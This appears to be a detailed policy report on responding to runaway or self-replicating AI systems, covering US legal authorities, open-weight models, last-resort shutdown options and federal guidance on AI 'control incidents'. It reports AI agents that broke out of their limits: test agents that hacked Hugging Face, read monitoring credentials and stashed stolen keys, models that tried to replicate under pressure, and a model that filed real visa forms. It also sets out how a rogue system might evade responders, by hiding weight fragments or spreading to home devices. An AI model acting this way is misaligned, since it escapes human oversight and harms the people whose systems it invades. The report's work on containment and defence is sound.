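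The German copy raises a question of sovereignty. The FBI could call the cloud company directly, and the company could stop the server under its own contract. If the company refused, German police could act under German law. The United States and Germany have both joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to keep a contact available around the clock for urgent requests. These contacts help preserve evidence quickly, but a formal request for the evidence itself can take months. If an American company owned the German data center, it could stop the copy itself, and a US court could order it to hand over data.

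Germany could also invite Cyber Command in. The command sends teams to partner countries to look for intruders on their networks, in what it calls "hunt forward" operations. Partner countries must make an agreement before a team deploys, and the U.S. Code refers to these agreements. Negotiating a new one would take too long, but an existing agreement might let a team start within days.

Lawyers disagree about whether Cyber Command could lawfully delete the German copy without Germany's consent. In 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer said that international law doesn't prohibit every cyber operation conducted in another country without its consent. Germany said in 2021 that cyber operations can violate sovereignty, though it accepted that very minor effects may not. Deleting one file might be minor enough. Doing so without asking would still be a poor way to treat an ally whose police could probably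 delete it themselves, especially since, according to an expert quoted by CyberScoop, France and other NATO members have already objected to American operations on foreign networks.

The hostile state might cooperate, although nobody would expect it to consent, because its government could have its own reasons to want a self-replicating AI system off its networks. A phone call might work faster than a military operation, but it would tell that government where to find the copy and its weights. If Cyber Command acted secretly and that government noticed, it might mistake the cleanup for an American attack, which is the reverse of the mistake that RAND's researchers worried about in the Robot Insurgency exercise.

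Technical preparation may take longer than legal approval. Cyber Command needs a way into the server that holds a copy of the AI, and a deletion method that works on that machine. If NSA already had access, an operation might take hours. Otherwise, specialists might need weeks to find a flaw that lets them in.

The slowest of the three cleanups would largely determine how well the response worked. Suppose the owners stopped the copies in Virginia and Germany on the first day, but the copy in the hostile state ran for another week. If it doubled every three days, as Zhou and Freeman expect of small models, there would be about five copies by the end of the week. At the hourly rate in the tests by Air and colleagues, new copies could appear in Virginia and Germany the same day.

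### What the 2026 directives say about AI incidents

No public order makes NSA or Cyber Command responsible for stopping a runaway AI system. The closest is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures of AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks on them. The public text never uses the term again or assigns the job to anyone. The definition covers an AI system that stops working properly or loses data, but it does not cover one that attacks other people's computers. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex by early September, which could assign the job.

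Other parts of NSPM-11 could help in an emergency. It directed NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to form partnerships with willing AI companies by early October. These could include sharing intelligence about threats, testing models together and improving security at data centers. It also called for a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems, and CISA and the FBI might need them.

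NSPM-11 could make a response harder because it says that a company should not be able to disable an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if the military depends on it. The rule protects troops from losing a tool during a mission. But if the military used the same model that had escaped, the developer might not be able to shut down every copy on its own. The Pentagon would need someone available at any hour who could approve the shutdown.

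Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, gave NSA's director the job of deciding which AI models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. If one of these models later escaped, NSA might already know what it could do, but the order doesn't mention responding to an escape. Townsend reports that in October, NSA joined CISA and NIST in publishing ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents.

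The White House's August 12 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), lets the Justice Department and DHS authorize vetted American companies to carry out some cyber operations abroad. The companies can spy on foreign cybercriminals' computers or disrupt them. Officials from both departments must approve each operation in writing, and they can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

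The program's targets have to be foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans, so it wouldn't cover an AI system that had escaped by accident. It might cover copies that a foreign gang had captured and was using. A company must stop and report if it finds it has hit a computer in the United States or one that an American controls. That could happen often with an AI system that keeps moving between countries.

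Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that Cyber Command also raised its budget request for a program called "AI for Cyber Operations" from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. According to budget documents, the command needs AI that can respond to threats faster than human operators. Such tools could be useful against a fast-moving AI system, but whoever approves an operation would have to decide beforehand how much the defending AI could do without further approval.

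### Whether to widen their powers at home

The first argument for giving NSA and Cyber Command more power at home is that CISA is short of staff, while Cyber Command has trained teams whose job is to fight capable intruders. The division between foreign and domestic work also helps foreign hackers. Paul Nakasone, who then led both organizations, told senators in 2021 that hackers used American servers because NSA couldn't watch them there. A runaway AI system could also end up on servers NSA can't watch, even without planning to, because so many of the world's data centers are in the United States.

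Civil liberties are the main reason for caution. Congress passed FISA after investigations in the 1970s revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans, including political activists. Searching private computers for AI copies would expose whatever else was on them, and the government might keep the power to do so long after the emergency. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, complains that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Rudd has not publicly pushed for a larger domestic role. In written answers about protecting elections, he said efforts against foreign actors should be "only foreign-focused".

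Some objections are also practical. Companies already hesitate to share information with CISA, even though it has no power to punish them. They might share less if their logs could end up with an intelligence agency. Military teams also have less experience than the FBI in collecting evidence that courts will accept.

Widening military power would also not close the main legal gap, which is that the FBI may be unable to get a warrant when nobody has committed a crime. If Congress closed that gap, the FBI could lead the work and Cyber Command could supply advice and equipment under the existing rules. CISA and the Pentagon could prepare now, without a new law, by agreeing on what a request for help should contain and which teams would answer it.

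## Responding when the model is open-weight and no developer is in control

If a runaway AI system uses an open-weight model, responders can't ask a developer to switch it off. They can instead look for the person who launched it, cut off its money and machines, and protect the computers it might reach next. These steps could slow the system and remove many of its copies, but each can fail, and responders probably couldn't prove they had found the last copy. Researchers have also studied last-resort measures, such as shutting down the internet, which would do more damage than most runaway systems would.

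### What responders lose when the weights are public

A company that hosts a private model can revoke keys, refuse requests and read the logs, but it can't do any of this for a model running on somebody else's computer. The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built never contacts an AI company, so a company's refusals and usage limits can't affect it. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't help either, because it doesn't cover open-weight models.

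An open-weight model's refusals offer little protection. Air and colleagues note that people can remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples).

Clean copies of the weights also stay available. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this. Hugging Face could remove a model from its site, but thousands of people might already have it, and any of them could post it again. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on one portable drive. Barnett says that verifying that every copy of a model is gone is an unsolved problem, even when the developer never released it.

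Responders need to delete only the copies of a popular model that are running with the runaway system's prompt. But anyone with the same public weights could write a similar prompt and start another runaway system.

### How far open models trail private ones

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best private models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match private models' earlier scores. It found that on December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best private models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

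The gap in hacking ability is wider than Kimi's overall gap. In October, the research group Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it scored about as well as the best private models had six or seven months earlier, in March or April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, a private model from February, succeeded in most of its runs in Air and colleagues' replication tests. GLM-5.3 may be about as good at replicating itself, though a hacking index doesn't measure replication directly.

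If the gap stays the same, people will be able to download a model that can break into a network like AISI's Zero Energy by about mid-2027. Defenders have until then to use private models to find and fix the same weaknesses.

### METR's account of rogue replication

METR, one of the groups that examined the July 2026 break-in, did early work on how an AI system might survive without a developer. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) calls the necessary ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system with this ability could make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. METR wanted to assess the danger from models whose weights had already leaked, so it did not require the system to steal its own weights. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models.

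Air and colleagues explain that in 2024 METR defined rogue replication as a separate kind of threat, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Citing that work, Barnett describes systems that might copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. Cryptocurrency could help such a system pay its bills, because it can hold a wallet without opening a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) notes that some replication tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

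In a 2023 paper, METR asked what a system might accomplish with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The question was a way of thinking about the risk, not a forecast. Rental prices give a rough idea of what that scale would cost. According to Air and colleagues, a single A100 GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour and can run the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself in their tests.

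| Copies, each on one rented GPU | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24 to $48 | About $9,000 to $18,000 |
| 1,000 | $24,000 to $48,000 | About $9 million to $18 million |
| 1,000,000 | $24 million to $48 million | About $9 billion to $18 billion |

A system that ran successful scams might be able to pay for a thousand copies. A million would be much harder, because the system would need billions of dollars a year and would have to rent a million GPUs without arousing suspicion. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes, but it has a government's resources and years of experience. A worm that used only captured machines would pay no rent, but the number of poorly protected machines with suitable GPUs would limit it.

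### What has changed since 2024

Models have become much better at replicating. In 2025, RepliBench, whose results AISI published, concluded that the five leading models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. A year later, small open-weight models completed the whole replication sequence against easy targets. The smaller Qwen models in those tests are small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card.

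Leading developers now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. Those rules covered only the companies' own models, so stricter ones wouldn't have stopped anyone from misusing Qwen or GLM, but they might have led to more testing, which would have helped responders know what to expect.

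No AI system is known to have escaped completely. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own restrictions, but that full escape was still hypothetical in October.

### What responders can still do

#### Find the person who launched it

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Investigators could start searching for that person by examining a captured copy of the agent. In the four-machine chain that Air and colleagues tested, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so every machine held the launcher's words, which might reveal their language or purpose. If the machines' owners had kept login records, investigators could also use them to trace the chain back from each machine to the previous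 one.

Whoever launched the system could face charges similar to those against Robert Morris, and might know how to shut the copies down. But an arrest wouldn't stop copies that needed no further instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a widely distributed worm like the one Guan and colleagues built might keep working after the original attacker was gone.

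An AI system may also spread without anyone intending it to. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of servers. A business running such an agent for ordinary work might not know that it had spread. The company that published the weights could explain how the model behaves but could not shut down the copies.

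#### Follow the payments and hosting accounts

If the copies rent their servers, investigators could trace the payments. They could find out which account rented a suspicious machine, then look for other machines paid for with the same card or cryptocurrency wallet, which might lead them to dozens of copies at several cloud companies. Every Bitcoin payment is publicly recorded, and an exchange that converts the coins into dollars can often identify its customer or freeze the account.

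The payment trail could also end with a person whose card the system had stolen. Copies could use separate wallets, or a cryptocurrency designed to hide payments. If the system ran entirely on captured machines, there might be no payments to follow.

#### Ask the hosts to act

Once investigators know where the copies are, they can ask the hosting companies to disconnect them. A large American cloud company would probably cooperate, but some small hosting companies advertise that they ignore complaints, and criminals already rent from them. A home computer has no hosting company, so an investigator would have to reach its owner through the internet provider.

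Officials could also ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take down the weights. This would slow copies that download the model again, but in tests by Air and colleagues, most successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were on. Removing the model could also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack.

#### Filter known infrastructure

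Internet providers and companies can block traffic to and from addresses that responders have linked to the system. This works best if many copies depend on a few machines, as with the worm built by Guan and colleagues.

Filtering would be less effective against the copies that Air and colleagues tested, because each ran its own model and needed nothing from outside after the transfer. Blocking a copy's address might isolate it, but any copies it had already made would have other addresses. Many customers can share one address, so a long blocklist would also cut off people uninvolved in the attack. Networks that didn't use the list would remain exposed.

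#### Patch the weaknesses it uses

Patching protects machines that the system hasn't reached. Guan and colleagues' worm gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 machines per run and installed itself on most of them, so defenders' best chance was to stop it before it got in. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists patching among the measures that still block such a worm, along with dividing up networks, canceling stolen logins and isolating infected machines.

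A patch can also show attackers where the flaw is. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack required one click from the user. A runaway system with a similar model could watch for new fixes and attack before most people had installed them.

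Responders might already have more software flaws than they can handle. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical vulnerabilities during what some called "Black October" and mentions a newspaper report that incident responders were under strain. Some older devices, like the routers in the Volt Typhoon case, will never get a fix, and a patch doesn't revoke logins that the AI system has already stolen.

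#### Seek help abroad

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that no single country could manage a widely spread incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. The quickest official way to get help abroad is usually for one police force to contact another. Interpol can pass an urgent message between police in almost every country, but it has no power to seize a server. To obtain evidence or have a machine seized, the Justice Department often has to make a formal request under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The other country's authorities then decide what their own law allows them to do, and the process can take months.

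The chain of copies that Air and colleagues tested shows how uneven this help could be. Canada, Finland and the United States belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, so their round-the-clock contacts could help save evidence. India, where the chain ended, doesn't appear to have joined, nor do China and Russia. Saving evidence doesn't stop a copy from running, so even a member country would need another legal power to disconnect it. If an AI system escaped by accident, police abroad might have the same difficulty as the FBI in showing that anyone committed a crime.

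In the PlugX operation, police in several countries could use the same method because French police had taken over the malware's control server. If an AI system had no central server, each country would have to find and remove the copies within its borders. If one country took a month to act, a single copy there could become about 1,000 if the number doubled every three days. Cyber Command might be able to disable copies abroad with the president's approval, but they would multiply at the same rate until it did.

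### Last-resort options

If these steps failed and the system threatened large numbers of lives, a government might consider measures that would harm everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary RAND study, examines three that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a government would produce by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the Earth. The pulse would disable electronic equipment in hospitals and power networks as well as the computers running the AI system. Barnett points out that some data centers are shielded against such a pulse, so copies of the AI there might survive while the people trying to remove them lost their own computers. A country beneath the explosion might also think it was under nuclear attack.

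Shutting down the internet would keep copies from reaching new victims, but each copy could keep running on its own machine. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult, according to Gruetzemacher. A partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI system, but Gruetzemacher expects the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere. Responders would also lose the networks they need to find copies and send out fixes.

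Vermeer's third option, still hypothetical, is software built to fight the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and destroy them. "Digital vermin" would multiply quickly and use up computing power the rogue AI needed. Gruetzemacher warns that the hunter/killer would probably have to be as unconstrained as the system it was chasing, which could leave responders with two AI systems they couldn't control. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete with a rogue AI.

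These options would work especially badly against a popular open-weight model. Thousands of people could have its weights on unplugged drives when the government acted, so someone could start the same system again after all the damage.

### When control is costly or impossible to regain

Deciding whether to use such measures requires a way to compare the harm they would cause with the harm from the AI system. Gruetzemacher starts by separating cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible.

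A response plan can't help if the AI is impossible to stop, so governments have to prevent that situation from arising. For example, autonomous robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorization, and power systems could have physical shutdown controls that hackers couldn't bypass. Such precautions might make it possible to stop the AI, though doing so would still be extremely costly.

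For the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that resist control. An accident might involve several AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Automatic cutoffs, like those that halt stock trading during a crash, could give people time to fix the problem. If a system resists control, officials would take increasingly severe steps, at the three levels shown in the table, and keep each step in place until they were confident it had worked.

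| Class | Scale of the response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to about one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down parts of a network or groups of data centers |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power or industrial production |

Officials should move up a class only when the harm from the incident is roughly as great as the harm the new measures would cause. The July 2026 break-in would have been Class 0 at most, because OpenAI could shut down its agents itself.

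An open-weight system spread across thousands of home devices would be harder to place. Gruetzemacher calls something similar an "ARA swarm", using the initials of METR's term, and says its members are unsophisticated individually but hard to eradicate as a group. Class 1 measures assume that the authorities can reach the machines the system depends on, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a capable system might evade these measures by spreading to consumer devices. Class 2 measures could stop more of the copies, but nobody would cut off a country's electricity to stop a swarm that mostly ran scams. Responders would probably have to treat it as a long-term nuisance and keep removing copies as they found them.

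Gruetzemacher also warns that a system could return as soon as officials lifted the restrictions. It might hide pieces of its weights on many household devices and reassemble them when news reports suggested the emergency was over. A system using a popular open-weight model wouldn't need to hide its weights, because it could download them again. It would only have to preserve its prompt and a small startup program, which would be much harder to find than a terabyte of weights.

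### Whether ordinary security controls are enough

Many security experts think talk of an AI takeover distracts from practical work. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, says companies can monitor their agents, restrict the agents' permissions and build stronger safeguards. These controls could have helped OpenAI in July, but they are less useful against someone who releases a self-replicating agent on purpose, because that person has no reason to restrict it. Potential victims would have to rely on controls in their own networks.

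Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild, because the machines they need exist essentially only in data centers. The size of the largest private models mostly supports him, although a copy might still run in someone else's data center. His argument doesn't apply to a small open-weight model that needs one GPU. Even a one-terabyte model can run on a single eight-GPU server, which anyone can rent.

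Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the agents would break in, stay on the machines or escape the police. Guan and colleagues have shown how a swarm could break in and persist, but only on 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. That is very weak evidence that one could take over the internet, especially since finding suitable machines remains a major obstacle. Martin's point about the police is less persuasive for an open-weight system, because its copies could be in dozens of countries and arresting whoever launched it might not stop them.

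Ordinary controls could probably keep such a system from spreading to most well-run networks. It would last longest on machines whose owners never applied those controls, and responders would have to find those owners one at a time.

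## What the 2025 AI Action Plan promised and what has been delivered

In July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to prepare for AI system failures. By December 2026, they had held a workshop, issued guidance to AI developers and started a clearinghouse for software flaws, but had not finished updating NIST's guide to cyber incident response. It was unclear whether CISA had revised its playbooks or whether a promised information-sharing center had opened. The most relevant result, a list of ten voluntary practices from October 2026, could help a developer keep control of its own agents but is much less useful for stopping a system that has already escaped.

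### The measures in the plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI, but one part covers incident response. Its aim, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), is that if AI systems fail, "the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". That wording fits an AI system that malfunctions at a power company better than one that hacks into it.

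| Measure | Who was responsible | What had appeared by December 2026 | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI to response standards and best practices | NIST, including CAISI | A workshop in May, guidance in October, a workshop report in November | The update to NIST's incident response guide |
| Add AI to response teams' technical tools, such as fly-away kits | NIST, including CAISI | Unclear | Whether any team has such a kit |
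| Revise CISA's response playbooks to cover AI | CISA | Unclear | Whether CISA has published the revisions |
| Share information about flaws in AI systems | Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence | A clearinghouse for software flaws in general | Lasting legal protection for companies that share |
| Set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | DHS | Unclear | Whether the center is operating |
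| Advise companies on AI flaws and AI-assisted attacks | DHS | CISA's guidance on AI agents in May and its alert in November | Any duty to follow the advice |

Fly-away kits are portable sets of equipment that a response team takes to a victim's site. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan's mention of them but doesn't list their contents. For a runaway AI system, a useful kit might include large drives for saving model weights, tools for recognizing common open-weight models, and a model that investigators can run without an internet connection. Hugging Face had to find such a model during its own emergency.

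CISA's response playbooks set out the steps civilian agencies follow after a break-in or the discovery of a serious flaw. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the revised playbooks would require agencies' chief information security officers to work with officials responsible for AI. If a department's own AI agent went wrong, the security officer might see only a strange login, while the chief AI officer would know which model the department was using and which company could turn it off.

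The information-sharing center would let companies and the government exchange warnings about threats to AI systems. Tevora's *The New Cybersecurity Frontier* describes DHS as its leader. If a cloud company found copies of a runaway model, the center could alert other cloud companies. CISA's existing partnership with industry could do much the same, so the new center would mostly be useful if it brought in AI companies that don't already take part.

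In November 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) was still urging the government to involve AI companies in the playbook revisions and the center, which suggests that neither was complete. It also recommended preparing contingency plans for AI emergencies, so that officials could act faster, and building closer links among the agencies that would have to respond.

Staff cuts at CISA may explain some of the slow progress. The plan also put little pressure on industry. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government.

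### CISA's collaboration playbook

CISA had already released a separate AI playbook in January 2025, before the White House published the plan. It was written for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. According to CISA (2025), the playbook explains how members can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and flaws, what protections they have when they do, and what CISA will do with the information. The agency tested the playbook's ideas in two tabletop exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI, and promised to update it regularly.

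CISA's playbook is a reasonable starting point for incidents in which someone attacks an AI system. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), by a NIST computer scientist, explains that a working definition NIST shares with the playbook gives AI the role of "victim or target". That definition would cover a hacker stealing a model's weights, but not the case of the July 2026 agents, which nobody had hacked. A company could still use the playbook's channels to tell CISA about a runaway system, but CISA would have to work out for itself how to respond.

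Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange that helps everyone learn, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body. CISA's playbook provides for information sharing, but someone who finds a copy of an AI system spreading at 2 a.m. needs a way to formally report it and an official who is ready to act on the report.

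### NIST's May workshop

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). They discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so the workshop covered more than CISA's playbook does.

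In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, published the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* in 2026. The guidebook warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system has gone wrong, so it recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan for those weeks before anyone deploys it. Such a plan could have helped OpenAI's staff on June 27, when they saw agents moving through the network and let the test continue. If the plan had been to pause any test they couldn't explain, they could have stopped this one without first understanding the agents' message board.

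NIST published its report on the workshop in November. The future work it lists includes an update to NIST's guide to cyber incident response (Special Publication 800-61), new resources for model developers, better ways to collect evidence, and clearer responsibilities for the companies that build, deploy and use AI systems. NIST had last revised the guide in 2025, and turning a workshop's findings into a standard normally takes time. But 16 months after the plan, the guide had advice on ordinary cyber incidents but not the promised additions on AI.

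### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, added two measures that could help before an emergency. One is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Gold Eagle, which the administration launched six weeks later, fits that description. If Gold Eagle gets a flaw fixed quickly, a self-replicating system has one fewer way to spread to machines whose owners install the fix.

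Under the order's other measure, developers can voluntarily give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Testers could then learn which kinds of flaw a model exploits well and how it tries to hide. If the model later escaped, they could tell responders what to look for.

But the arrangement is built around a planned release, so it would probably have missed the internal research model behind most of the July hacking. A model might also behave quite differently from the version its developer showed the government if it is later trained further or given different tools.

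### The October 2026 guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, is the closest thing the government has to instructions for a rogue AI agent. It covers agents that misbehave while a developer is training or testing them. Some press accounts describe it as guidance on rogue agents, while *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as guidance on test environments.

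The agencies use the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, for what most people call AI. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Despite the new term, the guidance also covers systems that aren't smarter than people.

#### What counts as a control incident

The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise human oversight or its operator's limits. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

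This definition is much broader than the one in the state reporting laws, because it requires no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. What OpenAI's staff saw on June 27 would probably have qualified, since the agents were already using a server in ways OpenAI had not allowed.

It also covers events that aren't cyber incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The department's systems were not compromised, so PPD-41, the directive that assigns lead agencies for cyber incidents, would have been little help in deciding who should respond.

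But the definition leaves out an agent that is following a person's orders, including those of a hacker who has tampered with it. So it would not count as a control incident if someone downloaded an open-weight model and told it to copy itself onto every machine it could reach. This is probably the more likely way for a self-replicating system to start. Responders could treat it as an ordinary cyberattack, but they would have to look elsewhere for advice on it.

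The NSA (2026) announcement is slightly confusing because it describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts". A developer who read only the announcement might not report an agent that had broken its restrictions without affecting anyone outside the company, even though the guidance would count this as a control incident.

#### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages. The two right-hand columns apply each practice to a runaway system.

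| Stage | Practice | While the developer still has control | After a copy has escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limits what agents can reach | No effect on the escaped copy |
| Prepare | 2. Build organizational and personnel readiness | Staff know who can stop a test | Useful if staff have rehearsed an escape |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Staff can catch an agent breaking its limits | The developer can't watch other people's machines |
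| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Agents find it harder to disable or fool the monitoring | Little effect |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Shows how the agent got around its controls | Helps investigators recognize copies |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stops the agent | Stops only the copies the developer hosts |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Makes a repeat less likely | Prevents more escapes |
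| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Gives outsiders early warning | Victims learn what to search for |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Lets agencies prepare | Brings in the agencies that can help with other people's machines |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Lets other developers check for the same problem | May reach victims nobody has identified |

Practice 1 has ten parts, several of which address what went wrong in July. Under it, developers should give agents only the access they need and, where possible, let them reach only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. That wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI, because the agents got out through its Artifactory server, which was the approved route for installing software. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit flaws and configuration errors, which is probably the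 more important advice.

Another part recommends limiting how agents communicate and running tests on single-use infrastructure, meaning servers that a developer discards after each test. OpenAI's agents left notes and stolen keys on a server that later agents also used. If OpenAI had replaced the server after every test, each new group would have had to start again.

The advice most relevant to self-replication is to look for and restrict channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. Developers should also have a way to stop agents quickly and a policy that triggers some responses automatically. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests more than five hours after the July 19 alert, and an automatic cutoff could have acted sooner.

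The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems test these controls. They warn developers to use AI testers only where an unexpected action couldn't harm critical systems, since the tester itself could act outside its permitted limits.

Under practice 2, a developer should decide in advance which signs indicate an incident and how to score its severity, then run drills. It should also have a way for outsiders to report its agents. This might have helped the owners of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used, if they had known the agents were OpenAI's.

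The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established incident-response firms. After an escape, a developer would probably need both, because the research groups know more about how models behave and the firms have more practice at tracing intruders and preserving evidence.

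Monitoring is difficult because agents produce more data than people can read. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. Practice 4 is important because a developer whose monitor fails may have nobody else watching. In July, the agents read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, though they aren't known to have switched it off.

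For the later stages, Hoefer describes advice to keep logs that agents can't alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report afterward. Developers should strengthen their controls before letting agents resume work. Johnson adds that executives should personally take part in decisions to pause or restart, after being briefed on the risks. OpenAI's tests resumed on July 7 while the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand the message board, so following this advice might have delayed the restart that led to the break-in.

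#### Systems that leave the developer's network

The guidance covers an agent that attacks outside computers, but most of its advice concerns machines the developer controls. That advice would have been enough to stop the July agents, because they ran on OpenAI's servers. If a copy is running on someone else's server, the developer's duty under the practices would mostly be to warn people and give them evidence, and someone else would have to remove the copy.

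The practices also don't settle who that would be. Hoefer names NIST, NSA and CISA as the agencies that can receive reports of incidents and near-misses. The FBI isn't among them, although it leads investigations and is the agency most likely to ask a judge for permission to delete copies. Under PPD-41, agencies are supposed to pass on news of a cyber incident quickly, so the FBI should hear about it, but a developer with an emergency would do better to call the FBI directly.

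All ten practices are voluntary. NSA "strongly" encourages every organization that uses these systems to adopt them, but the guidance sets no penalty for ignoring them. If most large developers adopt them, a victim could still cite them in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

#### The criticism that victims are left out

In a December 3 opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. It is unclear whether NIST or the other agencies have replied.

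The criticism is partly fair. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or test powerful agents, not for a hospital that finds a strange intruder on its network. Practice 8 would help the hospital only once the developer knew that its agent was responsible and had identified the victim. In July, OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agent had attacked Hugging Face.

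Victims have other federal advice. CISA published its alert on AI-driven intrusions three days before Parnes's article, and its containment steps would also work against a runaway agent. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance for organizations that adopt AI agents. That guidance could help a business control its own agents, but not somebody else's. Victims mainly lack a quick way to find out whose agent has attacked them and to reach someone at that company who can stop it. The government could provide this by keeping a list of emergency contacts at AI developers, whom any victim could reach through CISA.

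### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

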